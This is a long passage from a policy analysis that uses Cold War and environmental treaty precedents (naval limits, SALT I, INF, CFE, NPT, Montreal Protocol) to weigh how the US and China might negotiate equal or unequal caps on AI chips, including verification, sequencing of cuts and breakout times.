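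Kissinger considered a similar trade in 1974. He asked James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense, about letting the Soviets have more launchers in return for an American lead in launchers with MIRVs. Schlesinger rejected the idea because he thought a lead in MIRVs was worthless if the missiles lacked the accuracy and payload to destroy Soviet silos. The Senate had already asked for equal limits in any future treaty.

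In a close parallel, the United States might accept fewer AI chips than China, reasoning that its models and researchers are better. But if that technical lead disappeared while the chip limits stayed in force, the United States would be behind in both technology and chips. The five-year term of SALT I gave some protection against a similar outcome, because the United States expected its new submarines and bombers to be nearly ready when the limits expired.

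SALT I is a poor guide in the most important respect, though, because it stopped no American programme, whereas a cap on chips today would stop the world's largest AI construction programme.

### The INF Treaty

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that carried several warheads and could reach all of Western Europe. The United States had nothing comparable there. In 1979 its European allies agreed to accept new American missiles if negotiations failed to remove the threat.

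Talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles began in 1981. The United States proposed that neither side have any, which at the time meant that the Soviet Union would give up a large force and the United States would cancel a planned deployment. Moscow refused. According to *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns et al., 2012), it hoped that protests in Western Europe would stop the American deployment. The American missiles arrived in late 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out.

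By December 1987 the United States had 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 256 ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit*. That month the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* reports that the Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The gap in deployed warheads was even wider, at about 1,575 Soviet to 364 American, because each Soviet SS-20 missile carried three.

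The Soviet Union was well ahead in this class of weapon, but the American missiles could hit Soviet territory from Western Europe, while the Soviet ones could not reach the continental United States. Bohlen and colleagues conclude that the Soviets preferred to lose all their own missiles of this class rather than face the American ones. They could also do without theirs because their long-range missiles could still deter the United States, Britain, France and China.

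Mikhail Gorbachev greatly changed the Soviet position after he became leader in 1985. He doubted that the country should spend so much on its armed forces when its economy was in such trouble, and he wanted better relations abroad while he reformed the economy. The Soviet side dropped its earlier demands one after another. It also accepted inspections far beyond those in previous treaties, including up to 20 a year at short notice for the first three years, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

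These causes are hard to separate. The American deployment gave the Soviet Union something to gain from a deal, but two years of talks failed as the deployment approached, and talks succeeded only under a new Soviet leader. The record only partly supports advocates of negotiating from strength, who tend to credit the missiles.

The treaty suggests that the side with more weapons will cut deeply if the other side can offer to remove something it fears. China has no exact counterpart to the Pershing II. It could offer to stop developing AI that the United States fears, or perhaps to give up plans to sabotage American data centres. The first offer is serious only if China is close to building such AI, so a follower that is far behind has little to trade.

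The same authors describe a case where this exchange was missing. Russia has far more short-range nuclear weapons than the United States and relies on them to make up for its weaker conventional forces. They wrote in 2012 that Russia had been reluctant even to discuss limits. The United States had nothing to trade like the missiles of the 1980s, they noted, and Russia would probably demand the withdrawal of all American nuclear weapons from Europe in return.

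### The CFE Treaty

The clearest historical example of an equal ceiling is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in November 1990. It gave NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance, the same limits between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The Warsaw Pact had kept far more tanks and artillery in Europe than NATO for most of the Cold War, so it had to make deeper cuts.

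The Congressional Budget Office calculated how much each side would have to destroy. Its memorandum appears after *CFE Treaty Called "Some Reasonable and Decent Fences"*, a statement by Woolsey, the chief American negotiator. The percentages are shares of what each side held when the treaty was signed. The figures exclude East German weapons, which had just passed to NATO.

| Weapon | Limit for each alliance | Warsaw Pact cut | NATO cut |
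|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,191 (40%) | 3,615 (16%) |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 12,949 (30%) | None |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 6,953 (26%) | 118 (1%) |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 1,572 (19%) | None |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | None | None |

Under the CFE Treaty, the Warsaw Pact had to destroy about nine weapons for every one NATO destroyed. No single country could hold more than about two-thirds of its alliance's total, a rule that in practice affected only the Soviet Union. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) described the final balance between the superpowers as 23,000 to zero. The United States could avoid destroying anything by passing its surplus to allies, who would then scrap their oldest equipment.

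Some of the permitted weapons had to go into storage. Each alliance could have 20,000 tanks, but it had to keep at least 3,500 of them in designated depots and could take out no more than 550 at a time, for at most 42 days. A chip treaty could similarly let the leader keep part of its stock switched off under inspection. The leader would lose less than if it scrapped the chips, but the follower would have to trust the locks to keep them off.

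The Soviet Union also reduced its losses by moving tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, outside the area the treaty covered, before the signing. Some of this resulted from withdrawals it had already promised, and some was an attempt to avoid destroying the equipment. American officials had once predicted that the treaty would eliminate about 100,000 Soviet weapons. After complaints, Moscow promised to destroy at least 14,500 of the weapons it had moved. Owners of AI chips could also ship them to countries outside an agreement during negotiations. A chip treaty would need a baseline date early enough to prevent this, and would have to count chips by owner as well as by location.

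#### Was the Soviet Union still ahead?

The budget office also compared the two sides' ground forces in central Europe, accounting for quality as well as numbers. In 1988 the Warsaw Pact had an advantage of about 1.5 to 1. Unilateral cuts, mostly Soviet, reduced this to 1.2 to 1. The Pact then fell apart, leaving the Soviet Union roughly level with NATO. With the treaty in force, NATO would have an advantage of 1.7 to 1.

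Most of the Soviet lead had gone before anyone signed the CFE Treaty. Eastern European governments wanted Soviet troops to leave, and their agreements with Moscow already required the withdrawal. The encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty* calls the outcome inconceivable had the Cold War not been near its end. The Soviet Union was mostly giving up weapons that it could no longer station where they had been useful.

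In return, the Soviet Union got limits and inspections on NATO, which now included a united Germany. The Soviet advantage in tanks had been NATO's main reason for keeping thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe. General Colin Powell, the most senior American officer, told the Senate committee that the end of the conventional threat had made large nuclear reductions possible. These reductions followed within a year of the signing, though the treaty did not promise them.

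An agreement with unequal cuts can last if the side making the deeper cuts sees some use in the rest of the deal. Wilcox (2020), in *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, shows that Moscow stayed involved with that lopsided treaty from 1990 until 2015, although Russia had stopped observing its terms in 2007.

### What made the harder terms acceptable

The table compares the side that accepted the harder terms in each agreement.

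| Agreement | Who accepted more | Was it ahead in the limited weapons? | What it kept | What it gained or shed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | United States | In ships being built, but not in completed ones | The capacity to outbuild the others | Parity with Britain, and relief from a cost that Congress opposed |
| SALT I, 1972 | United States | No | Leads in warheads and bombers | A halt to the growth in Soviet missile launchers |
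| INF, 1987 | Soviet Union | Yes | Its long-range missiles | Removal of American missiles aimed at it, and lower military spending |
| CFE, 1990 | Soviet Union | In 1988, but hardly by the signing | Its nuclear arsenal and the weapons beyond the Urals | Limits on NATO, and relief from the cost of a surplus it could no longer use |

Each of these governments kept an important advantage elsewhere. Three of the four also shed a cost they were struggling to justify at home. The INF Treaty is the only case in which a side gave up all of a large, usable lead in the weapons concerned, and removing a direct threat seems to have mattered most there.

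These four agreements are a biased sample, though, because all of them succeeded. Almost any government that disarms keeps some advantage and saves some money, so the pattern could fit nearly every treaty. Cases where a government refused are a better test.

In 1927 Britain and the United States met in Geneva to extend the naval limits to cruisers. Britain had already accepted parity in battleships, but it wanted more cruisers than the United States because it had a worldwide empire to defend. The talks failed, and President Herbert Hoover and Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald had to settle the dispute themselves at the London conference three years later. Britain was willing to give up its lead in the most expensive ships, but not in the ships its trade depended on. Russia's refusal to discuss its short-range nuclear weapons fits this pattern, since it has no comparable advantage in conventional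 forces to fall back on. The Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to place atomic energy under international control, also failed, but more because of the order of its steps.

The pattern applies only partly to AI. If the United States accepted an equal ceiling on chips, it would still have its nuclear weapons, its allies and probably better models. The ceiling might also remove a threat it fears, if Chinese or American AI is dangerous enough. But having fewer chips has no obvious benefit for the United States in itself. If Parrack is right that the lead in chips is the most important American advantage in AI, chips are more like Britain's cruisers than its battleships.

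### Where warships and missiles mislead

Battleships and missiles cost money every year and earn nothing, so finance ministers were often the strongest supporters of disarmament. AI chips earn revenue, and the companies that own them are buying more because they expect to earn more. The historian Niall Ferguson, who favours a new détente based on AI arms control, estimates in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that AI could require up to $9 trillion of capital spending in the next five years. A cap would save the companies some of that money but also take away the income they were borrowing against.

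The precedents also involved property that governments owned. Hughes could offer to scrap American battleships because they belonged to the US Navy. Most American AI chips belong to a few private companies, whose shareholders would bear the loss unless the government paid them.

Economic trouble also played a large part in the past. The Soviet Union was in decline when it signed the two later treaties, and Britain was heavily in debt in 1921. Both governments needed economic relief more than their surplus weapons. The United States is in a very different position in AI, where its spending on data centres is a source of growth. The precedents are therefore better evidence of when a weakening power will accept deeper cuts than of when a confident one will. The main exception is the United States in 1921, but it was giving up ships that had not yet entered service.

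A freeze would also set back AI computing faster than it did navies. Under Hughes's plan, a battleship would serve for about 20 years before its owner could replace it, so a ten-year pause left every navy with useful ships. If AI computing capacity kept growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, a chip stock frozen for two years would be only 9% of what it would otherwise have become. The losses from a freeze would therefore grow quickly, and most of them would fall on the leader.

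Another objection is that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* opposes any formal agreement partly for this reason, and points to Japan's later exit from the naval limits as a warning. The claim about tonnage is too strong, because H100-equivalents measure chips in much the same way, and tonnage was also crude, since it ignored a ship's speed, guns and armour. But better algorithms can make the same chips several times as useful, which better software cannot do for an old battleship.

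Hughes's plan set no limits on naval aircraft because commercial aircraft could easily be adapted to replace them. The same problem applies to AI chips, which are even harder to separate by purpose. The CFE Treaty didn't have this problem with tanks. It let countries convert a small number into bulldozers and fire engines, and few people regretted losing the rest.

The United States today may resemble that of 1921 in one respect. Ferguson cites Data Center Watch's finding that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025. If that opposition grew, Washington could end up offering to give up chips that American companies would have struggled to install. The offer would then be a smaller sacrifice than it appeared, much as Harding's was, but also less impressive to Beijing.

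## Does restraint by the leader win the cooperation of other states?

An agreement between the United States and China would not last if other countries could build the AI that the two had given up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that the next most advanced country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The leader would also need help from the countries that make AI chips, since they could supply anyone who stayed outside the agreement.

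One argument for a tighter cap on the leader is that other states more readily join an agreement, enforce it and keep its rules when the strongest party has visibly limited itself. This legitimacy argument supports deeper cuts only if the leader's restraint itself changes what other states do. If they would cooperate anyway for money or to avoid sanctions, the leader gains no additional cooperation by giving up extra chips.

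### Why a leading state might limit its own power

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry, in *After Victory* (2001), studied what states do with the power they gain from winning a major war. A winner can dominate weaker states, abandon them, or build an order they will accept. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, while the winner knows its advantage will shrink. The winner can therefore offer to act through alliances and shared rules, and the others agree to take part instead of resisting. The winner gives up some immediate gains but spends less on forcing others to obey, and its rules may outlast its lead.

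Ikenberry expects a leading state to trade restraint for other states' cooperation when the gap in power is wide and the states are democracies, whose promises are easier to trust. His main example is the United States after 1945. The main foreign suppliers of AI chips and the tools to make them are Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which are all democracies, but China is not.

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power, reply that rules depend on who holds power. John Mearsheimer argued in "The False Promise of International Institutions" (1994) that institutions mostly reflect the interests of the strongest states and have little influence of their own. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's account of restraint but doubted that institutions could bind states as it described. In 2003, for example, the United States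 invaded Iraq without United Nations Security Council approval.

In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (1998), Ikenberry supported the case for restraint by pointing out that American alliances had survived the Soviet collapse, although realists expected them to weaken. But the United States also defended its allies and gave them access to its market, so the alliances' survival does not prove that restraint held them together.

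Even if Ikenberry is right, his theory gives only limited support to a tighter cap. After 1945 the United States remained far stronger than its allies and accepted some rules on how it used that strength. The closest equivalent in AI would be for the United States to let inspectors into its data centres and obey the same limits on training as everyone else. It could do that and still have more chips than China. The case for cutting hardware comes from the realist objection, because a state can ignore a rule overnight but cannot quickly replace scrapped chips.

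### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is a good test because it let the strongest states keep weapons that the other members had to renounce. It came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations. The treaty allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to have nuclear weapons. The other members promise not to acquire them and have a right to civilian nuclear technology.

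In return, Article VI commits all parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament. Gibbons (2021) describes this as a watered-down response to demands for a real commitment to disarm. Even the negotiator who introduced the wording in 1967 called it an "imperfect obligation", according to Chatham House's *Disarmament as Politics*. Many states without nuclear weapons would not accept a permanent treaty on these terms, so the negotiators limited it to 25 years, after which members would vote on extending it.

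### Does disarmament change what other states do?

Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, compared the arguments for and against a link between disarmament by the nuclear powers and other states' support for non-proliferation. He concluded that signs of commitment to disarmament tend to increase that support. In his summary for policymakers, the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress* (2013), he calls the likely effect modest.

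Knopf considered security, bargaining, norms, domestic politics and psychology, and found that people's reactions to unfairness give the strongest reason to expect nuclear cuts to win cooperation. States without nuclear weapons resent being asked to accept new duties while the nuclear powers neglect their old ones, and may refuse to help enforce the treaty even though they would be worse off if more countries got the bomb. The effect on a state that wants its own bomb is less certain, because it may care only about a regional rival. Cuts could backfire if allies lost confidence in American protection and built their own weapons, though Knopf thinks consulting them can prevent this.

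In *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, Kroenig (2016) found no statistical relationship between the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 and whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons. Arsenal size also did not predict whether states gave others sensitive nuclear help or how they voted on non-proliferation in the Security Council.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Knopf argues that other governments mostly ignore the number of warheads and look for signs that the nuclear powers intend to disarm eventually, such as ratifying a nuclear test ban. Kroenig's results also held for other measures of American nuclear weapons, but intentions to disarm are hard to measure.

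Neither finding gives much reason to expect that a tighter numerical cap on chips would win other states' cooperation. The previous sections showed that a deep cut is safer for the leader if it can rebuild its stock quickly. But if other states judge intentions, they will give the leader little credit for a cut it is visibly prepared to reverse.

Brazil provides the clearest evidence of a state withholding help. The International Atomic Energy Agency asks countries to sign an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives its inspectors wider access. Brazil's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015) repeats the government's policy of accepting further safeguards "only after" the nuclear powers have advanced their own disarmament. At the treaty's review conference in May, Brazil (2026) again insisted that Additional Protocols were voluntary and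 that non-proliferation could not be separated from disarmament.

Brazil may have motives besides fairness. It has developed its own uranium enrichment technology, which it wants to keep secret, and is building a nuclear-powered submarine. Around 140 other states have brought an Additional Protocol into force despite slow progress on disarmament. Gibbons also notes that Egypt refuses to sign one but still got Russia and China to agree to help with its planned reactor. Refusal might be rarer if suppliers penalized it.

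According to Reif (2013), a bipartisan American commission doubted in 2009 that cuts to the American nuclear arsenal would influence North Korea or Iran, but warned that other countries might withhold support if the nuclear powers did nothing more to reduce their reliance on nuclear weapons. The same reasoning suggests that American restraint on AI would do little to stop a government determined to cheat, but might make other governments more willing to report or punish the cheating.

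### How the treaty became permanent

When the 25 years ended in 1995, the members agreed without a vote to extend the treaty forever. The nuclear powers made promises in return, including to ban nuclear tests and to make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their weapons. The conference also strengthened the treaty's regular reviews and called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

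Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland (2025) argue in *A subtle call to greatness* that the United States won because it was the only superpower left. Other countries could no longer resist American pressure by turning to Moscow. American promises were unenforceable, and opponents gave up their only leverage, the threat to let the treaty lapse. American officials had also moved the conference from Geneva to New York, where more small countries had diplomats who could attend, and they expected most of these countries to vote with the United States.

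Reif, however, finds it hard to imagine the extension passing if the nuclear powers had denied any duty to disarm. This seems right, but it is evidence for the value of promising to disarm, and the United States got the extension without first keeping that promise. A leader in chips might also hope to win cooperation with a promise it has not yet kept, but it would have a harder time because China is now a powerful alternative partner for countries that want to resist American pressure.

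The nuclear powers' unkept promise on disarmament has since made the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) harder to strengthen. In May 2026, its members failed for the third consecutive time to agree on a review document. The main dispute was about Iran, but Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the five nuclear powers also worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Yet only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the treaty. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes the treaty's record as impressive, since far fewer countries have the bomb than analysts feared in the 1960s.

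*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), by Coe and Vaynman, offers a possible explanation for this success despite so much resentment. The superpowers had to work together to coerce some states into compliance, but they could do so only because most states complied willingly in return for benefits. If AI is similar, a joint threat from the United States and China could work against a few holdouts but not against dozens. A fair bargain would then help by keeping the number of holdouts small.

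### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is often the model for agreements in which rich countries act first. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Rich countries promised to halve their use by the end of the 1990s, and poor countries could wait ten years before starting. In 1990 the rich countries agreed to stop using CFCs by 2000. They also created a fund to pay poor countries' extra costs, starting with up to $240 million over three years. Members could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later could not export CFCs to them either. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

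The American contribution was hardly a sacrifice. Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) reproduces an official estimate that the cuts would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country took part, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. A leader that expected similar benefits from cutting its own chips would have reason to do so without the legitimacy argument.

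Rich countries agreed in 1987 to cut ozone-depleting chemicals first, but this did not persuade China and India to join the Montreal Protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the creation of a fund to help developing countries comply. The timing suggests that money was decisive but doesn't prove it, because rich countries had also deepened their own cuts at the meeting that created the fund, and the first trade restrictions had just taken effect.

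Taiwan cut CFCs on the Montreal Protocol's schedule for rich countries to avoid the treaty's trade restrictions, even though it received no payments. It is not a member of the United Nations, so it could not join the treaty, had no vote and could not claim money from the fund. Barrett attributes most of the treaty's success to the trade restrictions and the payments. Fairness probably mattered earlier, since China and India would hardly have discussed limits that the rich countries refused for themselves. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change also had rich countries cut first, but it had no comparable trade penalties, and the United States never joined.

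### Whose help would a cap on chips need?

A few countries could do more than all the others to enforce a cap on chips, or to undermine it.

| Country | Role in AI chips | Help it could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors | Records of every chip it makes, and limits on output |
| Netherlands | ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips | Limits on sales, and on servicing older machines in China |
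| Japan | Makes other essential equipment and most of the light-sensitive chemicals for advanced chips | Limits on exports to factories that inspectors cannot visit |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory | Sales records that would reveal undeclared processors |
| Hosts such as the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia | Provide land and power for data centres | Access for inspectors, and customs data on chips passing through |

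The United States has already obtained some of this help without limiting its own chips. After it restricted exports to China in 2022, Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) says that Washington dragged both countries in "unwillingly" and that they still resist parts of the policy. The American rules also cover many foreign products that depend on American technology, so a Dutch or Japanese company that ignored them would risk losing essential parts. This supports the realists, though reluctant partners may enforce only what they have to.

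These countries also have to worry about Chinese retaliation. In October 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factories, carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch suspended their order the next month. South Korea is exposed too, because Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory factories in China.

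If China joined the agreement, Washington and Beijing would be asking these countries for the same thing, and the danger of Chinese retaliation would largely disappear. China's signature would probably do more to win their help than a deeper American cut, though the cut would help indirectly if it persuaded China to sign.

A deeper American cut could make the suppliers less willing to cooperate. American companies buy most of the world's AI chips, so TSMC, ASML and SK Hynix would lose far more sales under a low American cap than under a low Chinese one. No supplier faced a comparable loss when the nuclear powers reduced their arsenals. Taiwan may also fear that the United States would be less committed to defending it if American companies needed fewer of its chips.

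The Cairo Review argues that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies, using TSMC's chips, were close to human-level AI. A cap that eased this fear would make Taiwan safer. But China would object to Taiwan signing as a state, so Taiwan would have to make its promises through a separate arrangement, perhaps one with its companies.

Countries that host data centres mostly want more chips. Washington can grant or refuse them export licences, which gives it considerable influence while American chips remain the best available. A host that could buy enough Chinese chips would have less reason to admit inspectors.

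### What China and developing countries ask for

China insists on the principle that states have unequal duties in nuclear arms control. Flatoff and Kimball report that in April 2026 its disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, rejected an American proposal for multilateral talks as an attempt to shift the "special and primary responsibilities" of the country with the largest arsenal onto others. He was clearly referring to the United States, although Russia's total stockpile is somewhat larger. Beijing could make the same argument about AI chips, where the American lead is far wider. But China is expanding its nuclear forces and joined the other nuclear powers in weakening the draft on disarmament, so its appeals to fairness are partly tactical.

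On AI itself, Chinese officials have talked mainly about access. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and complained about chip shortages. China's action plan, published the same day, promised to help developing countries build their own AI capacity and gave the United Nations a central role.

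In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) identify the role of the United Nations as one of the main disagreements between the US and Chinese governments. In September 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

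Developing countries have made similar demands. In July 2025, the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, called for AI governance through the United Nations and fairer access to the technology. India made wider access to computing power and data a main theme of the AI summit it hosted in February 2026.

Developing countries want a larger share of AI and a say in its rules, and a smaller American chip stock would give them neither. A strict worldwide cap might look to them like a repeat of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with the leading countries freezing development after securing the benefits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement has this problem, because every member would have to admit inspectors but only the United States and China would initially sit on the council. The institute suggests adding states with significant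 power or leverage over AI, which would probably include some chipmaking countries but leave out most developing ones.

### How much is legitimacy worth to the leader?

In the example from the section on slowing the race, a leader with an 80% chance of winning and a 25% risk of catastrophe valued racing at 63 points, an agreement that held at 68.6, and one that collapsed at 45. If the agreement holds only with the chipmaking countries' help, and there is an 80% chance they will help, its expected value is 63.9 points, barely more than racing.

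If a deeper cut raised this probability to 90%, the better odds would be worth about 2.4 points. The cut would be worthwhile if it lowered the value of life under the agreement from 70 points to 68, since the total would rise to 64.5, but not if it lowered that value to 65, even if it made the countries' help certain.

A ten-point increase may also be optimistic, given Kroenig's results and Knopf's expectation of a modest effect. Legitimacy is a good reason for the United States to accept inspections and obey the rules it wants others to follow, because refusing would give them an easy excuse to stay out. But it can justify giving up only slightly more chips than China, at most. A larger extra cut would make sense only if China offered enough in return.

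## What sequence and what compensation could protect the leader?

A leader that gives up most of its chips has to plan for the agreement failing. The order of the cuts partly determines how exposed it would be if that happened. Payments from its rival could also make up for some of what it gave away.

### Leaving openly and cheating in secret

The R Street Institute bases much of its case against signing any agreement with China on two historical failures. Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving the naval limits and then built whatever ships it wanted, after the other navies had spent years planning around the treaty. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built one of the largest germ-weapons programmes in history.

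Japan's exit did less damage than this suggests. The treaty required two years' notice, so the limits lasted until the end of 1936. Japan then completed two new battleships, while the United States completed ten between 1941 and 1944. Japan had the stronger fleet in the Pacific in December 1941, but the United States had more shipyards and could make up the lost time. A leader in chips would have to recover much faster, since China could finish a forbidden training run 145 days after leaving the agreement.

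The leader could also be the one to leave the agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a treaty based on easily changed network equipment would be just as easy to abandon, and cites the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal as an example.

The Soviet case is a weaker parallel. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and a germ-weapons plant can pass for a vaccine factory. The United States became suspicious after anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but it had no right to inspect the site, and Moscow admitted the programme only in 1992. A large AI project is easier to find because it uses so much electricity. To keep 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in sites too small for satellites to find reliably, China would have to spread them over at least 66 sites, which would make it hard to train one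 model on all of them. The parallel is closer for research on algorithms, which satellites cannot detect.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, describe a different failure, in which the other powers knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing effective about it. Inspectors' reports are of little use to a leading state that will not act on them. Dodge and Hochberg also argue that a treaty would bind the United States more tightly than China, because American courts would enforce it and the Communist Party could ignore it.

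They would rather deny China as much AI technology as possible. In a section they say Claude largely wrote, they cite estimates that Western control over the key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. If so, what the United States can offer in a trade is losing value, which is also a reason to bargain soon.

### Who could rebuild faster?

The leader's main protection is that it can get new chips faster than its rival. At the 2026 rates worked out earlier, the United States would add about 18 million H100-equivalents in a year, and China about 1.1 million from its own factories. Suppose a treaty capped each country at 1 million H100-equivalents and then collapsed, and each country put every chip it could get into a run of 10^28 operations. Without new chips, each would need 289 days, but with new chips at the 2026 rates, the United States would need about 90 days and China about 218.

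That advantage depends on the factories still running. A treaty that limits chip production might leave them idle, and even a working factory takes about three months to turn a blank wafer into an advanced chip. If American supplies took more than about five and a half months to resume while China's never stopped, China would finish first. Most of the factories that supply American companies are in Taiwan, so if a crisis over the island caused the breakdown, the leader could lose its advantage just when it needed it.

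### Inspection first or disarmament first?

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic work and inspect every country. Under his plan, no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out controls.

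Each order left one side exposed. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to scrap its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building any. The UN commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. A better sequence might not have saved it. The historian David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin would have wanted a bomb of his own in any case.

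Protecting the leader is easier with chips than with nuclear weapons. States can give up chips in instalments, so neither side has to give up everything before it learns whether the other is honest. While one hidden bomb could destroy a city, a few thousand hidden chips would change little.

### A first move that invites a reply

A leader can also move first without a treaty. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships. He called on the Soviet Union to do the same, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October. The two countries took thousands of warheads out of service much faster than they could have under a treaty. But neither inspected the other, and American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all its promises.

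Bush gave up little in his offer, because the weapons had lost most of their purpose when the Warsaw Pact collapsed, and he kept some of the naval ones in storage for a future crisis. He also urgently wanted Soviet warheads under secure control while the USSR was breaking up.

A first move can fail if the other side has no reason to match it. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to join him. The United States kept testing, and he ended the pause after 18 months.

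The United States would also move first under Kokotajlo's proposal that it regulate its own companies before approaching China. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he suggests requiring leading American companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. He thinks research and training may now take about half. He guesses that the change would slow American progress by 25% to 50%. If research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, cutting the research and training share from half to 20% would slow progress by 37%.

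On the chip counts used here, the United States would still have 3.2 million H100-equivalents in research, compared with 1 million for China if it put half its chips into research. Washington could also reverse the rule quickly, because no company would have given up any chips. If China then raced ahead recklessly, Kokotajlo would open talks on a deal. But the rule would give China no new reason to slow down, since China is behind and would be catching up. The rule seems more useful for testing China's intentions, at little sacrifice to the United States, than for getting China to cut back.

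### A schedule in four steps

To reach the equal ceiling of 1 million H100-equivalents from the first section, the two countries could begin by declaring their chips and admitting inspectors, then make three cuts. Friedman recommends this kind of gradual approach in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, with narrow obligations at first and concessions that each side can take back.

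In the table, the margin is the number of days the leader could wait after the follower secretly began a run of 10^28 operations and still finish its own run first.

| Step | Leader's chips | Follower's chips | Leader's breakout time | Follower's breakout time | Leader's margin if the follower hides nothing | Leader's margin if it hides 660,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration and inspection | 16 million | 2 million | 18 days | 145 days | 127 days | 127 days |
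| First cut | 8 million | 2 million | 36 days | 145 days | 109 days | 109 days |
| Second cut | 4 million | 1.5 million | 72 days | 193 days | 121 days | 72 days |
| Final cut | 1 million | 1 million | 289 days | 289 days | None | None (115 days too late) |

China is the more exposed side during the declarations because it would be showing inspectors where its chips are while the United States could still finish a forbidden run in 18 days. The Soviet Union would have been in much the same position under the Baruch Plan. Because of this exposure, China would probably want the first American cut within weeks.

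The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* shows how the two sides might move that quickly. Governments would start tracking their larger groups of chips before the treaty took effect. On the first day, inspectors would begin with groups of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents.

Smuggling could delay the declarations, because even the Chinese government may not know where all of China's chips are. As Kokotajlo points out, it then couldn't prove it was being honest even if it wanted a deal. He thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

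In the first cut, the United States gives up 8 million chips and China gives up none, so China's breakout time stays at 145 days. The United States would get continued inspections and whatever other compensation China provided, but no extra warning. It would still be fairly safe, with four times as many chips as China. China would want constant monitoring rather than monthly visits, since a 36-day American run could be nearly over by the time an inspector noticed it.

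If China had declared all 2 million of its chips, it would start giving some up at the second cut, when the ceiling falls to 1.5 million. If it had hidden 660,000, it would have declared only 1.34 million and would not have to give up any chips at that ceiling. The United States would have 72 days to react instead of 121.

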